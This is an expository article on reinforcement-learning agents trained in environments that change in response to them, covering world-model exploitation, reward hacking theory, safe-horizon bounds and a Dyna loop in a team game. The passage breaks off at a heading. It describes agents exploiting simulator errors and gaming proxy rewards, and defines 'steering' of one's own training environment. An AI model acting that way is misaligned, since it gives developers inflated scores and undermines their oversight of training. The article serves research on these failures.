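# Feedback loops between an AI agent and a training environment that changes in response to it

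## How a training environment comes to depend on the agent it trains

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a score for what it did, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Researchers have usually kept the environment fixed while the agent learned, using the same board game, maze, or set of programming exercises throughout. Many recent agents, a large share of them built on large language models (the text-predicting networks behind chatbots), train in environments that change during training because of what the agent did. For example, a learned model of the world takes in data from the agent's own attempts, or a program writes harder tasks once the agent has solved the easy ones.

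A training environment that changes in response to the agent is co-adapting, and the two form a feedback loop. This loop can keep training useful for longer than a fixed set of tasks would. It can also make both drift away from the target environment, the setting in which people want the agent to perform, such as a real kitchen or a live website. A simulator is whatever responds to the agent's actions during training in place of the target environment. It can be ordinary code, a learned model or a language model playing a role.

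### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At every step the environment is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a board, the contents of a shopping basket or the files on a disk. The agent takes an action. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. The agent often cannot see the whole state, according to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the environments used to train and test language-model agents. A web agent sees one browser tab, or the part of a page that fits on the screen, and has to infer the rest from what it has seen and done so far.

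The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy, written π, which assigns a probability to each available action. In a language-model agent the policy is the model itself, and an action is a stretch of text: a reply, a command, a call to a tool. One run from start to finish is a trajectory, or rollout. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

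The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Many experiments with language models use an update rule called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the rule compares each attempt with the others in its group. The advantage of attempt i is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0, the successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the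 model learns nothing from that task's rewards. This explains much of the interest in environments that adjust themselves.

### One update or two

Training in a fixed game changes one thing. Write πₜ for the policy in round t, E for the environment, and τₜ for the trajectories that the policy produces there. Then

πₜ₊₁ = Learn(πₜ, τₜ).

An agent's experience changes as it improves, even in an environment with fixed rules. A better chess player reaches different positions, but the rules of chess stay the same. A player who finds a winning line has learned something about chess, and the line will still win next week.

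In a co-adapting environment a second update runs beside the first:

πₜ₊₁ = Learn(πₜ, τₜ)
Eₜ₊₁ = Revise(Eₜ, τₜ)

The trajectories τₜ now come from πₜ acting in Eₜ, and they appear in both lines. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, draws the same distinction between updating the agent alone and updating the agent and environment jointly. It requires both sides to change at the same time and each to put pressure on the other's further development. An environment that becomes harder every thousand steps, whatever the agent does, does not form a feedback loop with the agent.

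*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to follow through a whole round. The agent answers requests by calling software tools. Asked for the price of an economy flight from Rivermist to Stonebrook, it guesses the airport codes instead of looking them up, gets a message that no route is available, and gives up. Ordinary training would record a reward of zero and run the next attempt under exactly the same conditions.

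In each round of SEAL, the training method of Hu and colleagues, the agent makes eight attempts at each of 32 tasks. Fixed rules then label every turn of every attempt with what went wrong, for example a missing tool call, an unnecessary one, or a wrong resulting state. GRPO updates the policy, using the labels to give extra weight to attempts whose failures have a clear cause and a clear repair. The tally of failures also determines which hints the agent sees in the next round, such as advice on how to recover from a common type of error. The tasks, tools, rewards and the program that checks success never change, and Hu and colleagues remove all the hints before they test the agent.

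With a seven-billion-parameter model, the trained agent solved 40.25% of 400 held-out tasks, compared with 30.75% after ordinary GRPO on the same training examples. The gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test tasks, and the agent beat ordinary GRPO with all three models tested. But each version was trained only once, so it is unknown how much of the 9.5-point gap would remain if the training were repeated.

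For the learner, training in a loop is much like ordinary training. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent builds three-dimensional scenes for a second agent to act in. The paper states that the second agent's update rule stays the same and only the mix of scenes drifts between rounds. The equation for the next policy, πₜ₊₁, does not refer to the equation for the next environment, Eₜ₊₁, so training improves the policy against the current environment without accounting for how that improvement will later change the environment.

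A small theoretical literature models environments that depend on the agent's policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and colleagues, 2022) introduced a setting in which deploying a policy changes both the rewards and the transition probabilities. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends this so that the environment's dynamics in round t depend on both the current policy and the dynamics in round t − 1. The extension is meant to represent users of a recommender system or a chatbot, who adjust their habits gradually when the platform changes.

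The goal is to find a stable policy, meaning one that is the best response to the environment its own use produces. Rank and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining against the latest environment converges on an approximately stable policy. The proof requires that the environment respond smoothly, that the influence of its past fade at some minimum rate, and that a penalty stop the policy from concentrating on a few situations. Their bound on the number of retrainings rises as that influence fades more slowly. If ε, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the new environment depends on the old one, raising ε from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the bound by between five and six.

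A stable policy is not necessarily the best one, however. A news recommender that has accustomed its readers to lurid headlines may do as well as any recommender could with those readers, yet do worse than one that had formed a different readership. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work in this line aimed only for stability, and seeks the optimum instead. Both goals are defined by reward in the environment the policy produces. That is reasonable when the environment consists of real users. When it is a simulator, the loop could stabilize around a simulator that no longer resembles anything outside it, and the convergence proof would still hold.

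### How the agent's behaviour gets into the update

"Revise" can take in the agent's behaviour through three channels: its trajectories, its scores and its outputs.

The agent's trajectories can shape the environment when the simulator is a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. The effect is like that of a navigation app that redraws its map every night from its users' journeys. The map becomes very accurate for the streets the app recommends and stays the same for streets it never sends anyone down. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot version from a system called WoVR. Training first refits the world model on real data and trajectories from the current policy, then improves the policy on experience generated by the refitted model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same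 arrangement for web browsing in a system called WebEvolver. Successful trajectories train both the agent and a model that predicts web pages, and that model then generates the pages for the next round.

An environment generator, a program or model that creates levels or tasks, can use the agent's scores to decide what the agent will face next. A maths app that moves a child on to harder sums after a run of right answers works the same way. Generators differ in what they aim for. RLVE, a collection of automatically checkable problem sets, raises the difficulty once the agent's success rate on the hardest current problems passes a threshold, while GenEnv rewards its generator for tasks that the agent solves at close to a chosen rate. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model writes several altered versions of the current environment, and the version on which the current mixture of policies does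 worst goes into the training set.

An environment depends on the agent's outputs when something the agent wrote or did helps determine the text or code of the next environment. For example, a call-centre trainee might practise with a colleague who plays the customer, while a supervisor reads the transcripts every evening and rewrites the colleague's script. In *EAU* (2026), a second agent does the supervisor's job. It reads the trajectories and training statistics, then changes the simulated user, the environment and some of the training settings through code. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) stores each programming task as a series of numbered versions. The task statement stays fixed, but the files and the automatic checker can change between versions as GRPO runs.

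An environment depends most directly on the agent when the agent writes it without a supervisor. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, describes several methods in which a single model both writes environments and solves them. In one of them, Self-Play SWE-RL, a model plants bugs in real software projects and then repairs them, and the results of both tasks train the same network. Zong and colleagues treat the half of a model that writes tasks as the environment of the half that solves them, because the task writer sets the conditions of the task, as an environment does, and does not compete or cooperate inside it.

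Many systems combine channels. COvolve uses scores to choose among environments and a language model to write them, and Self-Play SWE-RL likewise lets the success of the repairs influence which bugs the model learns to plant. The channels are still worth distinguishing because they differ in how much information they carry. A success rate is one number per task, so a generator that receives nothing else has no way to distinguish an honest solution from a trick that happened to pass. A trajectory contains far more information, but only about the places the agent visited. Text can contain almost anything the agent can write. How much of this information reaches the environment depends on the filter. SEAL reduces every attempt to a few labels and picks its hints from fixed templates, while a language model that rewrites code after reading whole transcripts is far less limited in what it can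 pick up.

### Why people build such loops

Li, Jin and colleagues list cost, danger and privacy among the obstacles to training agents through real interaction. They add that real situations do not repeat themselves, so an agent that makes a mistake cannot simply try again under the same conditions. Their example is a self-driving system learning on public roads. Hou and colleagues describe similar problems with robots, which learn slowly on physical hardware, are awkward to reset after each attempt and can do damage. Copying human demonstrations avoids the danger but teaches little about recovering from failure.

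A simulator does not have to be part of a feedback loop with the agent it trains. Li, Wang and colleagues classify text-based simulators by how tightly they are tied to training. A simulator can generate a single batch of practice data before training, respond to the agent during training while staying fixed, or continue to be trained alongside the agent. Coverage drift pushes developers towards the third option. As the agent's policy changes, the agent reaches situations that the simulator's training data did not cover, and there the simulated responses diverge from those of any real environment. The natural remedy is to train the simulator on fresh data from those situations, which closes the loop because the simulator then changes in response to the agent.

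The other main reason to make an environment depend on its agent is that the agent eventually stops learning from fixed tasks. Li, Jin and colleagues describe the mismatch between a dataset of fixed difficulty and a model whose ability keeps changing: material far beyond the model makes training unstable or stops it from converging, and material it has mastered yields no further gain. In GRPO, for example, tasks that the model always solves and tasks that it never solves both contribute advantages of zero, so only tasks that it sometimes solves are useful, and these change as the model learns. Liu and colleagues add that a static environment also fails to respond to problems that appear only once an agent is working in it. People can write new tasks by hand, but more slowly than a generator that uses the agent's scores and can run continuously.

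Zong and colleagues pooled results from across the literature and found that co-evolving the agent and its environment improved performance in most settings, though the gains shrank as training approached a plateau. Because these results were published, loops that failed are probably under-represented. For agents that train inside text-based world models, Li, Wang and colleagues say evidence for full co-evolution is rare outside web browsing. Zong and colleagues also warn that a rising success rate can hide exploitative behaviour. This is a more awkward problem than a small sample, because the environment that produces the score also changes during training.

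### Coupling, exploitation, leniency and steering

Coupling here means that the next environment depends on what the current policy did. It is not itself a fault, and it is distinct from three things that can go wrong.

Model exploitation occurs when a policy gains value from a simulator's errors and so ranks higher in the simulator than in the target environment. In a lenient environment, an agent can succeed where it would fail in the target environment, or can succeed more easily. Steering is behaviour that changes how the environment is updated and that training reinforces or selects because of that change.

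Exploitation and leniency can both occur without coupling. An agent can exploit a gap in a racing simulator's wall even if nobody ever edits the simulator, and a language model playing a customer may be too accommodating from the first day. A loop can make either fault better or worse, because new data may correct the error a policy was using or may improve the rest of the environment without correcting it.

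SEAL shows that an environment can adapt to its agent without lowering its standard of success. Its hints are a mild, deliberate form of leniency, since they make success easier to reach during training. But the checker still rejects everything it would have rejected before, and testing without hints shows whether the policy has come to depend on them.

Steering is the only one of the three that requires a loop, and it requires more than influence. Every agent in a co-adapting environment influences the updates, just as every driver who uses the navigation app affects its map. If one driver keeps cutting through a side street and the app begins to treat it as a main road, the driver has influenced the map, quite possibly by accident. This becomes steering if the changed map gives the driver shorter routes and the habit persists because of them, whether or not the driver ever works out why.

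## Exploiting the errors of a learned world model

Exploitation is easiest to study in a frozen world model, which developers train once on recorded experience and then leave unchanged while they train a policy on its predictions. If the policy scores well in the model but badly in the target environment, the cause is an error the model already had when policy training began.

### The controller that put out fireballs

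In a well-known example, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent for a level of the video game Doom without letting it play the game. In this level, monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the agent has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to a maximum of 2,100 (about a minute). An average of 750 over 100 runs counts as solving the level.

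The experiment began with 10,000 recorded runs of Doom by a player that acted at random. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. Another, which carries a memory from step to step, learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die, so it could simulate the game. The new player was a small controller with 1,088 parameters. An evolutionary search trained it entirely in the simulated game by keeping the versions that survived longest, and the controller was then tested in Doom.

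In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear, although Doom has no such rule. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a policy of this kind usually works by reaching situations unlike those in the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. They also point out that the controller received the predictor's memory as an input, as if a human player could read the game engine's internal variables as well as the screen. This access makes it much easier to find movements that push the engine into a harmless state.

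Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the imagined game less predictable. For each next frame, the predictor gives probabilities for several distinct outcomes, such as a monster firing or holding still, and the program draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the program almost always draws the most likely outcome, and at higher temperatures it draws unlikely ones more often. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game.

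| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The ± figures give the spread between runs. For comparison, a random player averages 210 in Doom, and the best earlier score on the public leaderboard was 820.

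At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost to the end of the imagined game but did no better than random play in the real one. The imagined monsters never fired, whatever the player did, because sampling never produced the outcome in which a fireball forms. The controller learned nothing because every policy survived in a game this lenient, so its survival did not depend on exploiting a particular trick.

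Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back. It probably also made precise tricks unreliable, since a movement that cancels a fireball in one predicted future may fail in another, while ordinary dodging still works. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in Doom than it had in training. At 1.30, fireballs moved so erratically that the player could die through bad luck alone, which left the controller less to learn from. The resulting policy was more cautious and consistent, but it barely passed the threshold of 750.

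Adding noise reduced exploitation, but Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the right amount. They ran Doom 100 times at each temperature setting and chose 1.15. The imagined score falls with every rise in temperature, so a developer who saw only the imagined scores would have chosen 0.10.

### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

An inflated score does no harm by itself. If a model added 500 steps to every controller's score, the best controller in the model would still be the best in the game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, therefore defines exploitation by how the model ranks policies rather than by the size of its error.

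Write J(π; T) for the expected return of policy π when the transition function is T. Two transition functions T and T′ are exploitable, for a given reward function and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J(π; T) > J(π′; T) and J(π′; T′) > J(π; T′).

Of the two policies, π performs better in the target environment T and π′ performs better in the world model T′.

An example adapted from a proof in the paper shows how little error this takes. Suppose a walking robot earns one point for every step it stays upright, and cannot get up after a fall. At γ = 0.9, a robot that never falls has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. In reality, short strides are safe and each long stride carries a 10% risk of falling, so always taking long strides has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.26. Now suppose a world model swaps the two risks, so that it predicts a return of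 10 for long strides and 5.26 for short ones. Its probabilities are never off by more than ten percentage points, yet a developer who trusts it will choose long strides, which earn about half as much as short ones.

A much less accurate model might predict that short strides cause a fall 20% of the time and long strides 50%. Its predicted returns, 3.57 for short strides and 1.82 for long strides, are far too low, but short strides still have the higher return. This model is therefore safer for choosing between these two policies, even though prediction error, the usual measure of a world model's quality, would favour the more accurate one.

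By this strict definition, the Doom scores suggest a reversal but do not prove one. Each controller's imagined score comes from a game at a different temperature, so the scores in that column come from five different models. A proper test would run two controllers in the same imagined game and then both in Doom.

### The same reversal in rewards

The definition deliberately copies an earlier one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions in a single environment: a true reward R, and a proxy R′ that stands in for it. The pair is hackable if some π and π′ satisfy

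J(π; R) > J(π′; R) and J(π′; R′) > J(π; R′).

In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, although those two rooms together are worth more. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it ranks no two cleaning plans in the wrong order, so the incomplete reward does no harm.

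Reward hacking exploits faulty scoring in an environment whose rules are right, whereas model exploitation can occur even when the scoring is right, because the environment's rules are wrong. In the case of the vanishing fireballs, survival was the right goal, but the controller achieved it in a game with a false rule. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising behaviours from AI research, lists this case among exploits of the environment, separately from hacked rewards.

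Every case of exploitation nevertheless has a counterpart in reward hacking. For any two policies that the learned model ranks in the wrong order, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* constructs a false reward that produces the same wrong ranking in the real environment. A policy's visit count for an action in a state is the discounted number of times it takes that action there. The false reward for that action and state is the visit count of the policy the model ranks higher, minus that of the policy that is actually better.

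For the walking robot, the construction gives a reward of 5.26 points for each long stride while upright, 4.74 for each attempted long stride after a fall, and minus 10 for each short stride. In the real environment, always taking long strides earns about 50 points under this absurd reward, and always taking short ones earns minus 100. The construction shows only that such a reward exists, and the reward the developers use may be flawless.

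An error in the reward function can change the ranking of policies in ways that no error in the transition function can. For example, if a machine gives one point for each press of its left button, a policy that always presses left ranks above one that always presses right. A proxy that rewards the right button instead reverses this ranking. No error in the transition function can reverse it, because neither policy's return depends on where the presses lead.

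### Why a reversed pair almost always exists

Two transition functions are equivalent if they rank every pair of policies the same way, ties included. According to the paper's main theorem, if a set of policies contains an open subset, any two transition functions that are not equivalent are exploitable, provided neither gives every policy the same return.

An open subset is, roughly, a policy together with every policy you can get from it by slightly changing its action probabilities, independently in each state. The set of all policies contains an open subset, and so do the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so the theorem still applies when training is restricted to either of those smaller sets.

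The proof is based on how small changes to a policy's action probabilities affect its return in reality and in the model. If the direction of steepest improvement differs between the two at some policy, some change raises one return and lowers the other. A small step in that direction and another in the opposite direction then give two policies whose order by real return is the reverse of their order by model return. If the directions of steepest improvement agree at every policy, the two transition functions rank all policies the same way.

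Skalse and colleagues had already proved the corresponding theorem for rewards, but their proof relied on the return being linear in the reward, and the return is not linear in the transition probabilities. The newer proof relies on the return being a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, and it yields the result for rewards as a special case.

The theorem adds less than the paper's title suggests. Even without it, two transition functions that are not equivalent must disagree about some pair of policies. Either they rank the pair in opposite orders, which is exploitation by definition, or one ranks the two policies equally and the other does not. The theorem adds that the disagreements cannot all be of the second kind. An inaccurate model could still rank every policy correctly, though in a complicated environment that would be a remarkable coincidence.

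Real policies may also fall outside the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and requires the set of possible policies to contain an open subset. A network with fewer parameters than the environment has states cannot adjust its behaviour in each state independently, so the set of policies it can represent contains no open subset. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, for example, has 1,088 parameters and a vast number of possible frames. The argument about slopes still gives reason to expect reversals, because a network with even two parameters will usually have some adjustment that helps in the model and hurts in reality.

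Developers often choose from a short list of policies instead, such as five saved versions of one policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list, there is a harmless imperfect proxy for the true reward. Its ranking of the policies differs from the true one only in which policies tie, so it never reverses the order of two policies. The 2026 paper adds a minor condition missing from the original statement. There is no such guarantee for transition functions.

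The counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy takes the rewarded action in both states, another in only one, and the third in neither. The three policies rank in the same order under every transition function, so no model can rank them differently from reality, harmlessly or otherwise. The paper describes exploitation as persisting in finite policy sets, but this counterexample doesn't show that, because exploitation is impossible in it. It remains an open question whether a simple condition could guarantee a harmless imperfect model for finite policy sets.

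### How far ahead an imperfect model is safe

Reversing the ranking of two nearly equal policies does little harm. The paper therefore adds a tolerance, ε, and calls a pair of transition functions ε-exploitable only if they rank two policies in opposite orders and, under each function, the higher-ranked policy is better by more than ε. This relaxed version does allow a guarantee.

The guarantee rests on the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 and Sam Lobel and Ronald Parr sharpened in 2024. It bounds the difference between a policy's return in a model and its return in reality. Let δ be the largest amount of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, taken over all states and actions. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count: 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1,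 the two returns differ by at most

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

In the worst case, the model and reality diverge with probability δ at each step, and the agent then earns the full reward at every later step in one and nothing in the other. The walking robot is an example of this case. With h = 10 and δ = 0.1, B is 10 − 5.26 = 4.74.

For a reversal with both margins above ε, the errors in the two policies' returns have to add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. That cannot happen if B is no larger than ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

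H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

As long as h is no greater than H, no set of policies contains a reversal larger than ε.

For a model with δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the maximum reward for a single step, the limit on the effective horizon is H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11. At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10, just inside the limit, and the largest possible reversal is 0.83 out of a maximum return of 10. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100, about nine times the limit, and the same 1% error allows a reversal of up to 49.7 out of 100. Restoring the guarantee would require reducing δ to about 0.0001, so a horizon ten times as long requires an error roughly a hundred times smaller.

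Few learned models are likely to meet this standard, because δ is the worst error anywhere, including in situations that no sensible policy reaches. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) cites driving models, which simulate a car on the pavement poorly because they have too little data on it. One such situation can push δ close to 1. H then shrinks to 1 + ε, or two steps in the example above.

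Typical errors in return are much smaller than worst-case bounds allow. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) derive a related bound for agents that learn the reward as well as the transitions. The bound requires, roughly, that small differences between states do not grow from step to step. They compared it with the actual gap in return on 525 small control problems with deliberately perturbed models. The gap never exceeded the bound and almost reached it in the most extreme cases, but in the median case the bound was about 65 times the gap.

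### From a reversed pair to a real loss

The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but its proof uses very small steps to find one, so the guaranteed loss may be tiny. The 2026 paper reports a search of random transition tables for exploitable models of a three-state environment at γ = 0.9. One model with δ = 0.81 allowed a reversal of at most 0.66, while a more accurate model with δ = 0.64 allowed one of 4.35. Comparing these values with the simulation lemma's bounds of 8.79 and 8.52 shows that δ alone predicts little about the damage.

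For hacking to occur, training also has to reach the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking. Their definition counts reversals even when training would never have found the better policy, and they give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed rewards for several environments and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

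Training moves towards whatever scores highest in the model rather than sampling policies at random, so it is drawn to errors that inflate the score. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) observes that errors in imagined training compound along the trajectories the policy chooses. *WoVR* (2026) describes this problem in robot training. Over a long imagined attempt, small errors build up until the footage looks plausible but breaks the laws of physics, and sometimes it ends in a success that would not have happened. Training then reinforces the actions that led there. *HaWMPO* (2026) addresses the same problem by scoring imagined footage for hallucination.

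WoVR's developers start some imagined attempts at key moments of the task, so that the model does not have to predict a long run-up to the decisive contact. The safe horizon suggests this should help, since errors accumulate over fewer predicted steps. Other systems filter imagined experience before the policy learns from it. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a strict filter discards useful practice, while a loose one admits states the model cannot predict. Ha and Schmidhuber faced much the same trade-off with temperature.

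Whether training makes the policy worse matters more to a developer than whether a reversed pair exists. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes an alternative definition of reward hacking, relative to a base policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the accompanying test for hacking, which is whether the policy that is best under the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Developers can test a world model in a similar way by measuring a policy in the target environment before and after it trains in the model.

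### Agents that learned in imperfect models

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) provides such a comparison for Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings, then practised inside the model by reinforcement learning, without interacting with the game. This practice changed only the small networks that choose actions and estimate returns, leaving the world model frozen.

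The model is imperfect. It works from only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or change. Of the 16 tasks a human tried inside it, 14 were possible. The agent's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, so a guarantee at ε = 1 would require δ below about nine in a million. Minecraft is far from the theorem's finite setting, but the figure roughly indicates how little protection the theory offers here.

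Practice in the model still helped the agent, so any errors it may have exploited did not outweigh what it learned. Over 1,000 hour-long games, the agent made an iron pickaxe 16.9% of the time when it had only imitated humans and 29.0% of the time after practicing in the model. After this practice it also found diamonds in 0.7% of games, up from none, though that is only seven games. Its success rate on the easy early items fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

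Several design choices probably limited the damage. A penalty kept the policy close to the imitated one, and every imagined attempt started from a recorded situation. The update rule used whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, but not by how much, so one greatly inflated reward could not dominate. The developers also trained the model's predictions on ordinary footage rather than the clips selected for success, to avoid biasing it toward predicting success. Hafner and colleagues report the agent's performance before and after practice but do not remove these safeguards one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered. Like the Doom controller, the policy had access to the world model's internal state.

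World models have since produced gains on physical robots too. *GroundedDream* (2026) compares practice in a world model before and after its dynamics are aligned with real physics. Across four tasks, practice in the aligned model raised real-world success by an average of 20 percentage points over the initial policy, compared with about 8 points for practice in the unaligned model.

*WoVR+* (2026) comes closer to testing whether policies rank in the same order in the model as on the real robot. It compared two policies on each of three tasks, with 120 attempts in the model and 120 on the real robot for each policy on each task. The rank correlation between imagined and real success rates was 0.94, which for six results without ties means that one neighbouring pair swapped places. Part of this agreement may reflect differences in difficulty between the tasks, whereas exploitation concerns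 how policies compare on the same task. The comparison was also made before any reinforcement learning in the model, so the policies had not yet had a chance to learn to exploit its errors.

In a separate test, the same developers used a model trained on 500 attempts to generate imagined ones, then trained the policy to imitate the successful ones. With fixed starting positions, the success rate rose from 71% to 91%. With randomized starting positions, it rose only from 72.7% to 76.6%, perhaps because the varied starts led to situations that the data had few examples of. A frozen model cannot fill such gaps. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber had already proposed refitting the model on the trained controller's experience in the real environment.

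## Retraining a world model on the agent's own experience

A frozen world model keeps its errors for as long as a policy trains in it. Refitting the model on data from the policy acting in the target environment should remove them, and in principle it should remove the exploited ones first. A policy that has learned to exploit an error will repeat the same behavior in the target environment, where it fails. The failure enters the data and the refitted model stops predicting success, so the policy no longer gains reward from that error in training.

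### When the argument holds

The argument has four premises. The policy has to try the exploit in the target environment, which may be slow or dangerous. The recordings of that attempt have to remain after any filtering and have enough weight relative to the older data to change the model's predictions. The model has to be able to represent what the recordings show. And refitting the model must not introduce a worse error elsewhere, for example in situations the new policy no longer visits.

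Even a loop that removes every exploited error can settle on a bad policy. In reality, the walking robot's safe short strides return 10 and its risky long ones return 5.26. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that long strides are safe and that short ones carry a 15% risk of a fall, which gives predicted returns of 10 for long strides and 4.26 for short ones. The policy chooses long strides, and the robot falls on one in ten. Refitting the model corrects this risk and lowers the predicted return for long strides to 5.26. That is still higher than 4.26, so the policy keeps choosing long strides, and the robot never collects the data that would show short ones are safe. It earns about half of what it could, even though the model now predicts the results of its long strides correctly.

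Retraining can correct errors that make an action look too good, because the policy tries the action and collects data that reveals the error. If an error makes an action look too bad, the policy avoids it and doesn't collect the data that would correct the error. The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes trying actions that look inferior. A policy might also avoid corrective data because training has rewarded it for doing so, but that possibility belongs under steering.

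### A Dyna loop in a ten-hero game

Most loops of this kind follow Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton described in 1991. The current policy acts in the target environment while a program records each state, action and what followed. The developers refit the world model on these recordings, usually together with older ones. The policy then improves by training on experience that the refitted model simulates, and returns to the target environment to produce the next recordings.

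In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) ran such a loop on a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight along three lanes. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base, and a game can last 6,000 time steps, or ticks. The world model tracks 206 units, including heroes, soldiers and towers. It was first trained on 2,000 recorded games played by scripted bots, random players and a neural network that comes with the game. The agent plays against that same network in both the world model's simulation and the real game.

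The policy learned only from imagined games. The real game provided recordings for training the model and test results for choosing between policies. Each imagined game ran for 1,400 ticks. Comparable systems typically limit imagined play to 15 to 20 steps so that errors have little time to accumulate.

Kieto's loop has no rounds, because its four parts run at the same time:

- One group of machines trains the world model without stopping. It draws a quarter of every batch of data from the current policy's hundred most recent games and releases a new version of the model about every seven minutes.
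- Another group trains the policy in the latest version.
- A collector plays the newest policy against the opponent in the real game and passes on the recordings.
- An evaluator plays 60 real games on each side of the map for every new policy.

The map's two sides, radiant and dire, are far from equal. No policy won a game as dire, not even the supplied network playing against itself, so the results below are for radiant only. They come from games that Kieto never used to make a training decision. Each row adds a change to the row above.

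| Training | Real games won |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| In imagination, with short episodes and the game's own reward | 0% |
| Long episodes and a reward for winning | 1.3% |
| More machines training the policy | 5.7% |
| Half the reward for experience points, with added rewards for progress | 33.7% |
| Continuous retraining of the world model | 53.0% |
| An anchor policy, and no penalty for dying | 70.2% |

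An agent trained only in imagination won no games at first and eventually won about a third. Much of that improvement came from halving the reward for experience points, which heroes collect as they play. Kieto made this change because the model gave too much reward for them, so it in effect manually corrected an error the agent could exploit. The supplied network is still the better player, since it wins all its games as Radiant against itself and needs less than half the time.

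The rows come from separate experiments of different lengths, so the rise from 33.7% to 53.0% does not isolate the effect of retraining. To measure that effect, Kieto started from the policy that won 53% and ran the same training recipe for 40 updates in a frozen copy of the old world model and, separately, in a frozen copy of the retrained one. Policies trained in the old model won 49.0% of 600 real games, and those trained in the retrained model won 58.2%. The difference is 9.2 points, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 14.7. The interval accounts for chance in the test games but not for variation between training runs, of which there were only two per model.

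The old model had become a poor place to train because it predicted the final policy's games badly. It predicted about the right number of tower falls on its original recordings, but 1.79 times the real number on 100 games played by the final policy. No version of the model had trained on those 100 games. After 200 ticks, its estimates of the towers' health were less accurate than assuming no change. The continuously retrained model predicted 1.16 times the real number of tower falls, and its average error in the heroes' positions was 9.7 map cells, compared with 22.8 for the old model. Overpredicting tower falls favoured the policy, since a team advances by destroying towers, and retraining removed most of this error, as expected from the self-correction argument.

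#### Why retraining was not enough

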